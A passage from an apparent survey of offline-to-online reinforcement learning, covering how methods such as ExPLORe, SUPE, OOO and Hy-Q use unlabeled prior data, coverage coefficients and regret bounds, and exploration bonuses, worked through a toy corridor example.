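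Bagot, Lefort and Matignon (2026), in *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, use nearly the same rule on a nine-by-nine grid with nine features. The agent could act optimally after 100 to 150 noisy reward observations. As they acknowledge, labelling all 81 cells would take no more observations than that, but their method requires no labels in advance. They tuned β by hand to fade from 1 to 0 between steps 50 and 150, which works if the search is over by then. In one version, where each feature marked a block of cells, the agent visited the blocks quickly but not every cell, since one step inside a block gives it all the information the features can express. Bagot and colleagues write that "we cannot proceed" if the features do not encode the reward.

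### Fine-tuning after reward-free pretraining

An agent that chooses among pretrained policies is limited to them, and *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* points out that they can't be expected to be optimal for a given task.

Fine-tuning can improve a policy learned without the task's reward. In *Unsupervised-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Park and Levine (2024) first train a network to place states so that the distance between two of them equals the number of steps from one to the other. They then train a policy to move in every direction in that space, pick the direction that suits the new task, and fine-tune. They also rescale the new rewards to match the size of the pretraining rewards, because a jump in scale can wreck the value estimates. The table shows ant-maze scores before and after fine-tuning for their method, U2O, and for methods that used the true reward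 throughout.

| Method | Largest maze, diverse data | Largest maze, play data | Large maze, diverse data | Large maze, play data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 13 → 29 | 17 → 29 | 40 → 59 | 41 → 51 |
| Cal-QL | 5 → 5 | 15 → 13 | 33 → 95 | 26 → 90 |
| U2O | 22 → 54 | 17 → 58 | 11 → 95 | 14 → 88 |

Pretraining without the reward did as well as pretraining with it in the large maze, and much better in the largest. Kim and colleagues attribute this to richer internal features, because training on many invented tasks keeps the network from representing different situations as the same. They expect less benefit when the data are narrow and already fit the task. The ant also receives the position of its goal before fine-tuning begins, so these scores show that reward-free pretraining transfers but are little evidence about how well the ant searches for a reward.

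### Optimistic labels for old data

In *Accelerating Exploration with Unlabeled Prior Data*, the paper with the lost keys, Li and colleagues do make the agent search. Their method, ExPLORe, has no separate pretraining. It fills in the blank reward column with hopeful guesses and revises them as the agent learns more. Each time the agent acts, the method

- adds the new step, with its real reward, to the online data
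- updates a model that predicts rewards from the online data
- updates a measure of novelty, the error of a network that learns to copy a fixed random network on the steps the agent has taken
- relabels the old data with the predicted reward plus the novelty, and trains the agent on old and new data together.

The copying error is small for familiar steps and large for unfamiliar ones, so the label is high where the agent has found reward and where it has not yet explored.

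Suppose the label for an unfamiliar step in the corridor is 1. The ten recorded steps to the right end then have a discounted total of 8.03, and the three steps to the left end have a total of 2.85, so the agent goes right first. When it arrives, the novelty of those steps fades and the real reward of 10 replaces it, which is worth 6.30 from cell 0. The left end's value is still only 2.85, so the agent keeps going right. If the right end had no reward, its value would have dropped towards zero and the agent would have tried the left.

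Optimistic reward labels on the offline data can draw the agent to places it has never been, whereas an exploration bonus on its own steps sends it back to the edge of what it has already reached.

Li and colleagues removed the rewards from the data for six ant mazes, three robot-hand tasks and three robot-arm tasks with camera images. In the mazes and the hand tasks, ExPLORe nearly matched an agent that had the true rewards for all the old data, and on one hand task it learned faster. Agents without the old data did poorly on both, with or without a novelty bonus. Labeling the old data with predicted rewards but no novelty bonus worked about as well as ExPLORe on the hand tasks but badly in the mazes, where the agent visited far less of the floor. ExPLORe fell furthest behind the agent with true rewards on the camera tasks.

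They also deleted every recorded step that moved up or right in the large maze, the directions toward the goal. No combination of the remaining steps leads from the start to the goal, and the agent with the true rewards failed. ExPLORe still learned the task, which surprised its designers. The remaining data still indicated which places were worth visiting, but the agent had to discover the movements itself.

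Pretraining the image network on the old data sped up ExPLORe on the camera tasks, but the same network with honest labels failed almost everywhere. *Accelerating exploration and representation learning with offline pre-training* (Mazoure, Bruce and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar pattern in NetHack, a dungeon game with 121 actions and games of up to a million steps. Features learned from recordings of human players, without actions or rewards, sped up learning when rewards were frequent but failed on versions with a single reward per game. There the agent also needed a reward for progress, computed by a model trained on the same recordings to estimate how many steps separate two screens, because the features alone did not direct its exploration.

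### Searching with skills

Recordings also contain movements that the agent can reuse. In *Leveraging Skills from Unlabeled Prior Data for Efficient Online Exploration*, Wilcoxson, Li and colleagues (2024) cut trajectories into four-step pieces and train a network to reproduce each piece from a short code. Online, a second policy chooses a code every four steps. Their method, SUPE, also trains this second policy on the old data, with ExPLORe's optimistic labels on whole pieces.

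Longer moves make random search much more effective. In a corridor where any step left ends the episode, an agent choosing randomly between four steps left and four steps right would reach +10 in one of eight episodes on average, compared with one in 1,024 if it moved one step at a time. For a reward 50 cells away, the chance rises from about one in 10¹⁵ to one in 8,192.

Across 42 sparse-reward tasks in eight groups, SUPE beat earlier methods in most groups. Only SUPE had any success at the end of training in the two larger mazes for a simulated humanoid. ExPLORe achieved little outside the easier ant mazes and a task with a single cube. In the ant mazes, SUPE also first reached the goal sooner than the other methods, so it explores better rather than only learning faster after finding the goal. Removing the novelty term made its results much worse. Pieces of four steps worked better than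 pieces of two or eight.

The skills stay frozen online, and Wilcoxson and colleagues say this is a weakness when the pretrained skills are poor. *MO2* (Salter, Wulfmeier and colleagues, 2022) also freezes its skills. These skills end at junctions and doorways, where recorded routes divide, and an online controller learns only which skill to start next. Salter and colleagues state that they assume the offline data contain every skill the new task needs.

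### If nobody ever went there

Li and colleagues tested ExPLORe after deleting the offline data around the goal, and its success rate was zero. No transitions near the goal remained for ExPLORe to label with optimistic rewards, so the agent had no incentive to explore beyond the data.

Successor features fail more completely. In the data with only leftward walks, no recorded step arrives at +10, so the second entry of ψ is zero for everything the agent has learned. OpTI-BFM's rule multiplies β by that zero, so the bonus for the right end is zero however large β is. A neural network may output a nonzero value there, but that value would only be a guess.

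Skills can still help if the gap in the data is small. A simulated ant that has learned to walk in all directions elsewhere may be able to cross an unrecorded stretch of floor, but it needs an incentive to go there. When Li and colleagues added a novelty bonus to the steps the agent took online, ExPLORe learned to reach the goal in the large maze even though the data contained nothing near the goal.

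## How much must the offline data cover?

ExPLORe's success depended on which places the offline data covered. Theorists measure coverage with a single number, the coverage coefficient, and use it to prove how many episodes an agent needs and when no amount of offline data is enough.

### The coverage coefficient

Most of this theory fixes the length of an episode at H steps, leaves out the discount and keeps every reward between 0 and 1. Let d_h(s, a) be the probability that a policy is in state s and takes action a at step h. Write d* for the best policy and d^off for the behaviour policy. The coverage coefficient is the largest ratio between them:

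C* = max d*_h(s, a) / d^off_h(s, a)

The maximum runs over all states, actions and steps. *Policy Finetuning* (Xie, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) sets 0/0 to 0, so a state-action pair that neither policy reaches at a given step does not count.

The best policy in the corridor always takes all ten steps to the right, so the ratio depends only on how often the behaviour policy takes the rarest of those steps.

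| Behaviour policy | Probability of the rarest step on the way to +10 | C* |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 1 | 1 |
| Straight right in 1% of episodes, straight left in the rest | 0.01 | 100 |
| Toss a coin in every cell | 1/1,024 | 1,024 |
| Straight right to +8, then back | 0 | infinite |
| Always left | 0 | infinite |

If 1 per cent of episodes follow the best path, the coefficient is at most 100 whatever happens in the other episodes, because extra steps to the right can only lower it.

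The figure for the coin is large because it counts visits to cell 9 only at step 10, and a coin-tossing agent is there at that step only if its first nine steps are all to the right. The agent reaches +10 in 23 per cent of its episodes, but the formula leaves out later arrivals because it is meant for environments whose rules can change from one step to the next. In a corridor whose rules never change, visits at any step can be counted, and the largest ratio is only 13/3, or about 4.3.

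The coefficient describes the behaviour policy, not the dataset sampled from it. A policy that goes right in 1 per cent of episodes has a coefficient of 100, but a dataset of 100 of its episodes has a 37 per cent chance of including none that go right.

The coefficient also depends on the best policy, which the agent does not know. The 100 walks to the left have an infinite coefficient if there is a reward of 10 at the right end. If the right end is empty, going left is best and the same walks have a coefficient of 1. Nobody can tell from the records alone which case applies.

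### What an offline guarantee costs

Xie and colleagues prove that a pessimistic algorithm can find a policy within ε of the best one from about

H³SC* / ε²

recorded episodes, where S is the number of states. The expression leaves out constants and logarithms and holds for small ε. It matches the known lower limit when C* is at least 2, so no offline method can do much better in the worst case.

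The amount of data needed grows in proportion to C*. If the share of walks to the right falls from 1 per cent to half a per cent, the agent needs twice as many episodes, because it needs a certain number of samples of the rarest step on the route. Halving ε quadruples the requirement. The corridor needs far less data than the bound, because it is deterministic and one recorded walk to +10 shows the whole route.

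If C* is infinite, so is the bound. Li, Zhan and colleagues (*Reward-agnostic Fine-tuning*, 2023) note that C* is finite only if the data cover every state and action that the best policy reaches, and that an agent with only offline data generally cannot avoid this requirement.

### Regret, and a guarantee that stops at the data

An agent that goes on learning online can repair poor coverage, and theorists judge it in two ways. The suboptimality gap is how far its final policy falls short of the best one. The regret adds up the shortfall of every policy it used along the way:

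Regret(K) = (V* − V^π₁) + (V* − V^π₂) + … + (V* − V^π_K)

where π_k is the policy in episode k. With the corridor's discounted returns, an agent that walks left forever loses 5.40 per episode, so its regret grows in proportion to K. A good online algorithm keeps its regret to a multiple of √K. Between episode 100 and episode 10,000, its total loss then grows tenfold while its average loss per episode falls to a tenth.

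*Hybrid RL* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) proves a result of this kind for hybrid Q-learning, or Hy-Q. The agent repeatedly fits its Q-values to the offline data and its own episodes together, then collects new data by acting greedily on those Q-values. It uses no exploration bonus and no pessimism. The proof needs four assumptions.

- Coverage: the data cover some good policy π, in the sense that the coefficient C_π below is finite.
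- Completeness: the set F of functions that the learner can represent contains the true Q-values. For every f in F, it also contains Tf, the result of applying the backward recursion to f once.
- Low bilinear rank: a short list of d numbers is enough to describe how the average recursion error of any f varies with the policy that acts.
- Regression: the learner can solve least-squares problems over F.

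Song and colleagues measure coverage by recursion errors instead of visits:

C_π = max over f in F of [sum over h of E_π(Tf − f)] / √[sum over h of E_data((Tf − f)²)]

with a minimum of 0. It is large if some f fits the data well but is badly wrong along π's route. Their bound on the total shortfall over T rounds, leaving out constants and logarithms of T, is

max(C_π, 1) × V_max × √(dH²T log(|F|/δ))

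where V_max is the largest possible return, |F| is the number of functions in F and δ is the probability that the bound fails.

The bound holds against any policy π, but it is informative only if C_π is finite. With the leftward data, the coefficient for going right is infinite, because a function can be exact on all three recorded steps and wrong on every step to the right. The coefficient for going left is finite, and an agent that always goes left meets the bound against that policy with no shortfall.

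The proof shows why Hy-Q needs no exploration bonus. If the fitted values are accurate on the data and along the route of the agent's own policy, that policy is at least as good as any policy the data cover. If the values are wrong along that route, the agent has collected the data that will correct them. In the corridor, a table of values that starts at zero sends the agent left. The values along that route are accurate, so the agent has nothing to correct and stays at 0.90.

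Hy-Q's experiments used data that met the coverage assumption. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that gives points only after long sequences of correct moves, Hy-Q learned nearly ten times faster than an online method with a novelty bonus. At least half of its 100,000 recorded steps came from an expert who had already found the rewards.

### When a reference policy saves nothing

Xie and colleagues ask how much a reference policy μ can speed up online learning. Their agent may run μ or any other policy, and every episode counts towards its total. It can run μ throughout and learn offline from the results, which takes about H³SC*/ε² episodes. It can also ignore μ and explore from scratch, which takes about H³SA/ε², where A is the number of actions. Their lower bound for any algorithm at all is a constant times

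H³S × min(C*, A) / ε²

If C* is finite, no mixture of the two approaches can improve on the better one by more than logarithmic factors in the worst case. The corridor has two actions, and a reference policy that goes right once in a hundred episodes has a coefficient of 100, so by this measure the agent should ignore that policy.

The proof's hard cases are environments made of many separate choices among A actions. At each choice, the reference policy picks with equal probability among K = min(C*, A) actions, which always include the best one. The agent can therefore rule out the other actions, but it must still try all K.

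A combination can help when the coverage breaks off partway. Xie and colleagues assume that μ covers the best policy up to step h* with a coefficient C_p, and possibly not at all afterwards. Their method, HOOVI, follows μ for the first h* steps, explores optimistically from there, and then learns the early steps offline. It needs about

[H²h*SC_p + (H − h*)³SA(C_p)²] / ε²

episodes. Suppose μ walks right to +8 and then turns back, so that H = 10, h* = 8 and C_p = 1. The top of the fraction is then 816S, against 2,000S for exploring from scratch. If C_p is 3, it is 2,544S and the reference policy no longer helps.

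An alternative is to follow μ to +8 and then move at random. The coefficient is then finite, but it doubles with each additional step in the gap, from 4 for a gap of two steps to about 10¹⁵ for a gap of 50.

### Spending online episodes on the gaps

Offline data often cost almost nothing, so Wagenmaker and Pacchiano (2022), in *Leveraging Offline Data in Online Reinforcement Learning*, count only the online episodes. They assume a linear environment. A known list of d features φ(s, a) describes each state and action, and both the rewards and the probabilities of the next state are linear in those features. Their offline-to-online coefficient at each step is

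C_o2o = min over π_exp, max over π, of φ_πᵀ(TΛ_exp + Λ_off)⁻¹φ_π / max((V* − V^π)², ε²)

Here φ_π is the average feature vector of policy π at that step. The matrix Λ_off measures how much offline data there is in each direction of the feature space, and TΛ_exp measures the same for T online episodes run with the exploration policy π_exp. The numerator is the remaining uncertainty about π, and the denominator is small when π is nearly the best policy. A large value means the agent still knows too little about a policy that might be the best.

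With one feature for each state and action, the first step left from cell 0 has 100 records and going left falls short by 5.40, so its fraction is about 0.0003. The fraction for going right is 100/T after T exploratory walks to the right, with ε = 0.1. Almost all the online episodes should therefore go right.

Wagenmaker and Pacchiano's algorithm, FTPedel, collects about the smallest number of online episodes that brings the coefficient below a set threshold. They prove that, up to factors of H, no algorithm can collect fewer and still guarantee a policy within ε of the best. They also give an example where combining offline data with online episodes works better than using either alone. This doesn't contradict Xie and colleagues, who count every episode toward their agent's total.

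They also distinguish finding a good policy from verifying that it is good, and verifying takes broader coverage. If the corridor's right end is empty, a pessimistic agent trained on the leftward walks has the best policy, but it cannot verify this without data about the right.

Li and colleagues remove the linear assumption for environments small enough to store in a table. They let the data miss a fraction σ of the best policy's steps:

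C*(σ) = min over G of max over (s, a, h) in G of d*_h(s, a) / d^off_h(s, a)

G is any set of states, actions and steps such that the best policy spends at most a fraction σ of its time outside it. Walks from 0 to +8 miss the last two of the best policy's ten steps, so C*(σ) is infinite when σ is below 0.2 and equals 1 when σ is 0.2. For the leftward walks, C*(σ) is infinite for every σ below 1.

Their algorithm first roughly estimates which states and actions each policy would visit and which ones the offline data cover. One exploration policy then imitates the offline data while another visits the parts that the data cover badly. Finally, a pessimistic offline method learns from all the data. The agent receives the reward function only after it has finished collecting data, so its exploration uses no rewards.

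The number of online episodes needed for exploration may only need to grow with σ, which is 1 for an agent without offline data. For the walks to +8, that would mean about a fifth as many episodes. The pessimistic last stage resembles the one in Mark and colleagues' OOO.

### The best division of the problem

Both algorithms solve difficult optimisation problems to decide where to explore. *A Natural Extension To Online Algorithms For Hybrid RL With Limited Coverage* (Tan and Xu, 2024) shows that an optimistic online algorithm can get a similar benefit if it starts with the offline data in its memory.

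Their algorithm, DISC-GOLF, keeps every function in F that fits the offline and online data almost as well as the best fit does. In each episode it

- picks the function in this set that promises the highest return from the start
- acts greedily on that function for the whole episode
- adds the new steps to its memory and discards the functions that no longer fit.

In the corridor, every function that fits the leftward walks gives the left a value close to the true one. Nothing limits the value of the right, so the agent goes there when it follows the function that predicts the most reward. If a function predicts a large reward at +3, the agent goes to +3, finds none and discards that function. The agent stops exploring only when no remaining function predicts more reward than it can actually get.

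To bound the regret, Tan and Xu divide all combinations of state, action and step into a covered part X_off and an uncovered part X_on. With N_off offline episodes and N_on online ones, the regret is at most a constant times

min over divisions of [√(βH⁴N_on × (N_on/N_off) × c_off(X_off)) + √(βH⁴N_on × c_on(X_on))]

with high probability. The factor β grows with the logarithm of the size of F and of the number of episodes. Like Song and colleagues, they assume completeness, but they don't assume that the data cover the best policy.

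c_off(X_off) is a coverage coefficient for the covered part only. It compares the average squared recursion error that any policy could encounter there with the average squared error in the data. In the tabular case, it is at most the largest ratio of visits for any policy, so the data must cover that part well for every policy, not just the best one. c_on(X_on) measures how often the agent's estimates can still be badly wrong in the uncovered part. In the tabular case, it is at most about the number of uncovered state-action pairs at any one step, times a logarithm.

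The agent behaves the same however an analyst divides the covered part from the uncovered part. The proof works for every division, so the regret also obeys the bound for the best one. It works for every division because regret comes from errors in value along the agent's own route, and each error falls in one part or the other. Past data limit the errors in the covered part, and the agent's own experience limits those in the uncovered part.

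Suppose 1 per cent of the recorded walks go right, so the steps to the right have a ratio of 100. With 100,000 offline episodes and 100 online ones, N_on/N_off times this ratio is 0.1, and the bound is smaller if the steps count as covered. With 1,000 offline episodes the product is 10, and the bound is smaller if they count as uncovered. Whether a step counts as covered therefore depends partly on how many online episodes the agent will run relative to the number of offline ones.

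With very few online episodes, only the second term remains, so the bound depends only on the uncovered pairs. With very many, the analyst can treat every pair as uncovered, which gives the usual bound for learning online from scratch. The offline data can therefore never make the guarantee worse in order of growth, but they can also be nearly useless. In the corridor, the leftward walks leave at least 21 of the 24 pairs uncovered, so the second term falls by at most about 6 per cent.

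Tan and Xu give versions for linear environments and for environments with a small hidden state behind rich observations. In the linear case, a factor of d² for learning from scratch becomes d × d_on, where d is the total number of feature dimensions and d_on is the number in the part the offline data doesn't cover. They also show how to adapt the argument to other online algorithms.

The simulations are small. In one, an agent decides each year whether to cut a forest or let it grow, and starts with 100 recorded trajectories. When the records came from poor or random behaviour, the agent explored more of what the records didn't cover than an agent that started without any. When they came from the best policy, it stayed closer to what they covered.

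The other simulation used a reduced version of Tetris, with data from random play. The agent covered the environment in fewer episodes with the data than without them. However, Tan and Xu restricted this test to the features that the random play had covered, so it shows faster exploration of those features but gives little evidence about a goal far from the data. In both simulations, they measured coverage and did not compare the rewards earned.

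### Different data for different aims

Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Augmenting Online RL with Offline Data is All You Need*, use one algorithm for both the final policy and the regret. It estimates the value of each policy and its uncertainty from the offline and online data together. While learning, it picks the policy with the highest value plus uncertainty. At the end, it returns the policy with the highest value minus uncertainty. With N₀ offline and N₁ online episodes, the bounds are

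suboptimality gap ≈ 1 / √(N₀/C(π*) + N₁)

regret ≈ N₁ / √(N₀/C(π⁻) + N₁)

leaving out logarithms and a factor for the size of the problem. Huang and colleagues also prove lower bounds of the same form.

C(π) is the squared ratio of the uncertainty about π's value to the uncertainty about the behaviour policy's value, when both values are estimated from the offline data. C(π*) is this ratio for the best policy, and C(π⁻) is the largest ratio among policies that are worse than the best by more than a small margin. An offline dataset of N₀ episodes is worth N₀/C online episodes. If C is 100, then 10,000 offline episodes are worth 100 online ones, and if C is infinite they are worth none.

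Huang and colleagues describe their coefficient, C(π), as lower than the usual one, but the inequality in their table puts the square root of C(π), not C(π) itself, below the usual ratio. When 1 per cent of corridor walks go right, their approximate formula gives about 630, compared with 100 for C*, so the 10,000 walks are worth about 16 online episodes.

The two bounds improve with different data. Recordings of the best policy make C(π*) equal to 1 and help the agent return a good final policy, but they may not reduce regret, because the agent doesn't know that they show the best policy and still has to try the alternatives. In one of the paper's simulations, an agent that started with such recordings had slightly higher regret than an agent with none, because it tried more of the poor actions that the data lacked.

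Data on poor behaviour can reduce regret by ruling out bad options in advance. The leftward walks are such data, but they don't help because C(π⁻) takes the worst case over all inferior policies. One of these walks right to +5 and turns back, and the data contain nothing about it.

### When the environment changes between phases

All the results so far assume that the offline data come from the environment in which the agent will act. Suppose instead that a wall stood between cells 3 and 4 during the recorded walks but is gone when the online phase begins. The data cover the step right from cell 3 very well but are wrong about where it now leads.

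Zhang and Sinclair (2026), in *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs*, study environments whose transition probabilities are a weighted sum of d known components. The weights differ between the two phases by at most Δ, which the designer must know. The coverage τ measures how much the M offline episodes reveal, per episode, about the combination of weights that they reveal least about. The regret over K online episodes is at most about

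min{[BH²d√K + H⁴d^(3/2)Δ√K√(M/τ)] × √log(1 + H³K/(τM)), BH²d√K}

where B limits the size of the weights. The last expression is the usual bound without offline data. The agent keeps two estimates, one from online data alone and one from all the data, and considers only weights consistent with both. Misleading recordings therefore can't push its guarantee above the online-only one.

With good coverage, M = K² offline episodes and Δ no larger than about 1/K, the regret over K online episodes grows only like log K. For 1,000 online episodes, this requires a million recorded episodes and a shift of at most about 0.001. If the agent has one weight for each possible transition, removing the wall changes four weights by 1, two for the step right from cell 3 and two for the step left from cell 4, so Δ is 2. The bound is then no better than the one for learning online from scratch.

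Collecting more data from the old environment does not help much, because for large M the part of the bound due to the shift levels off at about ΔK/τ, up to factors of H and d. This amounts to a fixed loss per episode.

Zhang and Sinclair also show that covering the best policy of the old environment isn't enough, because the new one may have a different best policy. Their coverage measure therefore includes every direction in the space of weights. They assume the agent knows the rewards, so their main theorem applies to changed routes, not undiscovered rewards.

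### From the theorems to deep networks

The corridor is an easy environment by a related measure, even though the leftward data are as bad as possible. Liu, Viano and Cevher (2023), in *What can online reinforcement learning with function approximation benefit from general coverage*, build on a result that an agent can learn efficiently online, with no data at all, if some imaginary dataset would cover every policy well. The smallest coefficient that such a dataset could have is

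C_cov = max over h of [sum over (s, a) of the highest probability with which any policy reaches (s, a) at step h]

In the corridor this is 12, because at any step the agent is in one of at most six cells and has two actions in each.

An optimistic agent with a table of values treats every untried state-action pair as worth 10, so each episode either includes an untried pair or follows the best route it knows. The leftward data leaves 21 of the 24 pairs untried, so the agent needs at most 21 episodes to settle on the route to +10. The pretrained agent with 10 per cent random moves needs about six trillion episodes on average.

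Deep fine-tuning methods mostly resemble the second agent. Song and colleagues note that most deep methods for online learning explore at random and cannot search strategically, and Liu and colleagues cite proofs that this kind of exploration is inefficient. IQL and TD3+BC also pull the policy towards the recorded actions. Tan and Xu class the theory behind Cal-QL with results that require the data to cover the best policy, and they conjecture that optimism is unnecessary only when the agent doesn't need to try unseen actions.

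Optimism is harder to add to a network than to a table. DISC-GOLF has to search all the functions that fit the data for the most promising one, and nobody knows how to do this exactly for a large neural network. Designers also cannot check whether a network satisfies the completeness assumption. In a table, the value of an untried step stays the same until the agent tries it, but training a network on steps to the left can also lower its estimates for steps to the right, so the optimism may disappear before the agent acts on it.

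In practice, researchers use substitutes such as the bonus for new states that helped OOO in the hammer task and the mazes. The proofs above do not cover agents that use these substitutes, so only experiments can show whether a given bonus makes an agent explore far enough.

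## Which ways of exploring find the missing reward?

An exploration bonus gives the agent something to earn in unfamiliar states even if the environment gives no reward there.

### Paying for novelty

The simplest version counts. The agent keeps a tally n(s, a) of how often it has taken action a in state s, and learns from

r(s, a) + c / √n(s, a)

where c is a weight that the designer chooses. In the corridor, cells 1 to 9 are all new to an agent that has only walked left. If arriving in each of them pays c the first time, a walk to cell 9 is worth

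c × (1 + 0.95 + … + 0.95⁸) = c × (1 − 0.95⁹) / 0.05 = 7.4c

The left end is worth 0.90, so the agent prefers to walk right once c exceeds about 0.12, even if it expects no reward at the far end. One more step then earns the reward of 10.

This assumes that the agent can see all nine bonuses in advance. A learning agent usually finds them one at a time, and the bonuses for the nearer cells may have worn off before it reaches the farther ones. If only cell 9 is still new, a trip there followed by the walk back to the left end returns 0.66c + 0.36. That exceeds 0.90 only if c is above 0.82, nearly seven times the first figure. The required weight therefore depends on how far away the reward is, which the designer doesn't know.

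Counting also requires states to recur, and a walking robot is almost never in exactly the same position twice. Random network distillation (RND), which Burda and colleagues introduced in 2018, replaces the tally with the copying error that ExPLORe uses to measure novelty. If f̂ is the fixed random network and f is the one that learns to copy it, the bonus is

bonus(s) = ‖f(s) − f̂(s)‖²

If f̂ outputs 0.7 for an unvisited state and f predicts 0.2, the bonus is (0.7 − 0.2)² = 0.25. After enough visits, f also outputs 0.7 and the bonus disappears.

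The designer has to decide whether the recorded states count as visited. If they don't, the two cells on the way to the left end also give a bonus, and the corridor's threshold rises from 0.12 to 0.17 until those bonuses fade. McInroe, Jelley and colleagues (2024), in *Planning to Go Out-of-Distribution in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this by training the predictor on the offline data before the online phase.

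### What a bonus does to a pretrained agent

An agent can't explore during offline training, so McInroe and colleagues pretrained theirs on the task reward alone and added the exploration bonus only during online fine-tuning, which lasted 50,000 steps. They tested bonus weights of 0, 0.1, 1, 10 and 50 on a simulated running robot and a two-legged walker, using offline data from random actions. Small weights made almost no difference on the running robot. Large weights caused returns to drop sharply at the start of fine-tuning on both robots, and the agents lost the benefit of pretraining.

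Their explanation is that the sudden change of reward ruins the pretrained value network, which then ruins the policy. In the corridor, a pretrained network outputs values below 1, but with c = 10 the bonuses for new cells alone make the walk right worth 74. Fitting numbers that large changes the network's weights so much that little of the earlier learning is likely to survive. However, the drop in returns is not conclusive evidence for this explanation, because an agent that follows a heavy bonus will neglect the task even if its pretrained knowledge is intact. The experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

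SUPE, the skill-based method of Wilcoxson and colleagues, was much less sensitive to the weight, performing about equally well at 2, 8 and 16. This may be because the policy that chooses its skills starts online learning from scratch, so the bonus has no pretrained value network to damage.

A bonus that fades does only temporary harm, but it fades slowly. With a weight of 10, a count bonus falls to a tenth of a reward of 1 after the agent has tried a state-action pair 10,000 times, and a budget of 500,000 steps allows that for at most 50 pairs. Mark and colleagues' RND bonus grew during training in the ant maze with the missing goal, and it didn't approach zero in a task where a simulated hand moves an object. This may be partly because RND implementations usually rescale the bonus by its recent spread, which can partly undo a decline.

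The designer can instead reduce the weight on a fixed schedule. Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, lowered the weight linearly to zero by the middle of training and found that this worked better than keeping it constant. After that, an agent that still hasn't found the reward gets no further help.

### One policy to explore, another to keep

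OOO, the method of Mark and colleagues, leaves the bonus in place and discards the policy that learned from it. It works in three stages:

- pretrain an exploration policy on the offline data, using the task reward plus the bonus
- let only this policy act, and keep updating it on the offline and online data together
- train a new policy from scratch on all the data with a pessimistic method and the task reward alone, and use this one for the task.

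The exploration policy can be poor at the task as long as it sometimes reaches the reward. Suppose it collects 1,000 corridor episodes, of which ten go straight to +10 and the rest go left. With τ = 0.9, IQL estimates the value of cell 0 as 1.35. The step right is worth 6.30 and the step left 0.90, so with β = 10 their copying weights are exp(49.5) and exp(−4.5). The new policy steps right almost every time, although only 1% of the recorded episodes did.

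Neural networks learn less efficiently from rare examples. If five of 1.5 million stored steps earned a reward, only about one in 1,200 random batches of 256 would contain one. Mark and colleagues therefore draw a fixed share of each batch from the rewarded steps. This doesn't affect exploration, because the policy trained on these batches never acts.

Mark and colleagues tested whether the new policy does better because its fresh networks haven't lost plasticity. They trained a policy from scratch but left the bonus in its reward. It did much worse than OOO, which suggests that the bonus is the main problem. On six standard tasks whose data include successes, OOO raised IQL's average score from 67 to 84. The largest gain was on the object-moving task, from 23 to 61, where adding a bonus to plain IQL had lowered its score.

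The last stage also needs pessimism, because the new policy never acts and so can't correct extrapolation errors. This is why TD3's value estimates exploded when Mark and colleagues used it in this stage.

Earlier work that Mark and colleagues cite suggested that ordinary methods suffice once the agent has explored enough. Both findings could be right. The corridor has only 24 state-action pairs, and a few dozen exploratory episodes can cover them all, after which plain Q-learning makes no such errors. But the ant has eight motors with continuous settings, and no amount of exploration can cover all their combinations in every part of a maze.

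OOO needs extra computation. With IQL, the last stage took two million training updates, and the result can depend on that stage's settings. Starting each final policy from the previous one would save time, but in the ant maze this did significantly worse than starting from scratch.

*Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) extends decoupling to language models. A bonus drives one model's exploration while a separate student model learns the task. The student still did better than the original model when the weight on the bonus was very large. This suggests that separating exploration from learning makes the choice of weight less critical, which matters because the right weight depends on where the reward is.

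### Exploring where the estimates disagree

Instead of paying for new states, an agent can try actions whose value it is unsure of. It trains several value networks from different starting points and picks the action with the highest

Q_mean(s, a) + λ × Q_std(s, a)

where Q_mean is their average estimate, Q_std is their standard deviation, and λ sets how much uncertainty counts. This is an upper confidence bound (UCB) rule. It leaves the reward alone, so it can't upset the pretrained values in the way a bonus does.

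Suppose two networks in the corridor estimate the value of stepping right as 0.2 and 0.4. The average is 0.3 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so the agent steps right only if λ is above 6. If both networks happen to output 0.3, the standard deviation is 0 and no λ is large enough, so disagreement can fail to reveal missing data.

McInroe and colleagues tested whether it matters which networks the agent compares. They trained groups of reward models, value networks, transition models and policies on data from random behaviour. Each group ranked 2,500 steps taken by an expert from most to least uncertain. A rank correlation of 1 means two groups gave the same order, and −1 means the orders were reversed.

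| Groups compared | Half-cheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Reward and value | −0.26 | −0.13 |
| Reward and transition | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| Reward and policy | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Value and transition | 0.55 | −0.57 |
| Value and policy | −0.41 | −0.67 |
| Transition and policy | 0.08 | 0.53 |

The value and transition groups largely agreed on the running robot but largely contradicted each other on the hopping one. A UCB agent would therefore explore different places depending on which group it used, and the designer can't know in advance which group would lead it towards the reward. The rule also considers only one step ahead, so the agent can miss an unremarkable step that leads somewhere unfamiliar.

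An agent can also use the error of a single model to decide when to collect more data. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on 31 tasks with agents that learn a model of their environment and train inside it. In a small maze, an agent that acted for itself reached the goal. A second agent, trained only on the first one's complete records, failed because it entered places where its model was wrong and couldn't recover. A third, which used its model's error to decide when to collect extra data, matched the first with extra interaction equal to about 6 per cent of the offline dataset. However, the records came from an agent that had solved the task, so the result shows how little extra data an agent can need to repair its model but is weak evidence about finding a reward that nobody has reached.

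### Planning a few steps outside the data

McInroe and colleagues propose PTGOOD, which estimates how likely each state and action is under the behaviour policy, then plans a short route through unlikely ones.

For the first part, it trains an encoder that turns a state-action pair x into a short code z. The training encourages the encoder to give similar codes to a pair and to a copy of it with about 1 per cent of noise. A mixture of 32 bell-shaped distributions then describes where the codes of the offline data lie. PTGOOD scores a pair by its rate:

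R(x) = log e(z|x) − log m(z)

Here e(z|x) is the density that the encoder gives to the code for that pair, and m(z) is the density of the same code across the whole offline dataset. If e is 1, the rate is 2.3 when m is 0.1 and 9.2 when m is 0.0001. A high rate therefore means that the behaviour policy would rarely have produced that pair.

At every step, the planner then

- samples w actions from the current policy and adds a little random noise to each
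- predicts the next state for each action with a learned model of the environment
- repeats the sampling and prediction for d further steps, which produces a tree of possible futures
- adds up the rates along the branches and takes the first action whose branches have the highest total.

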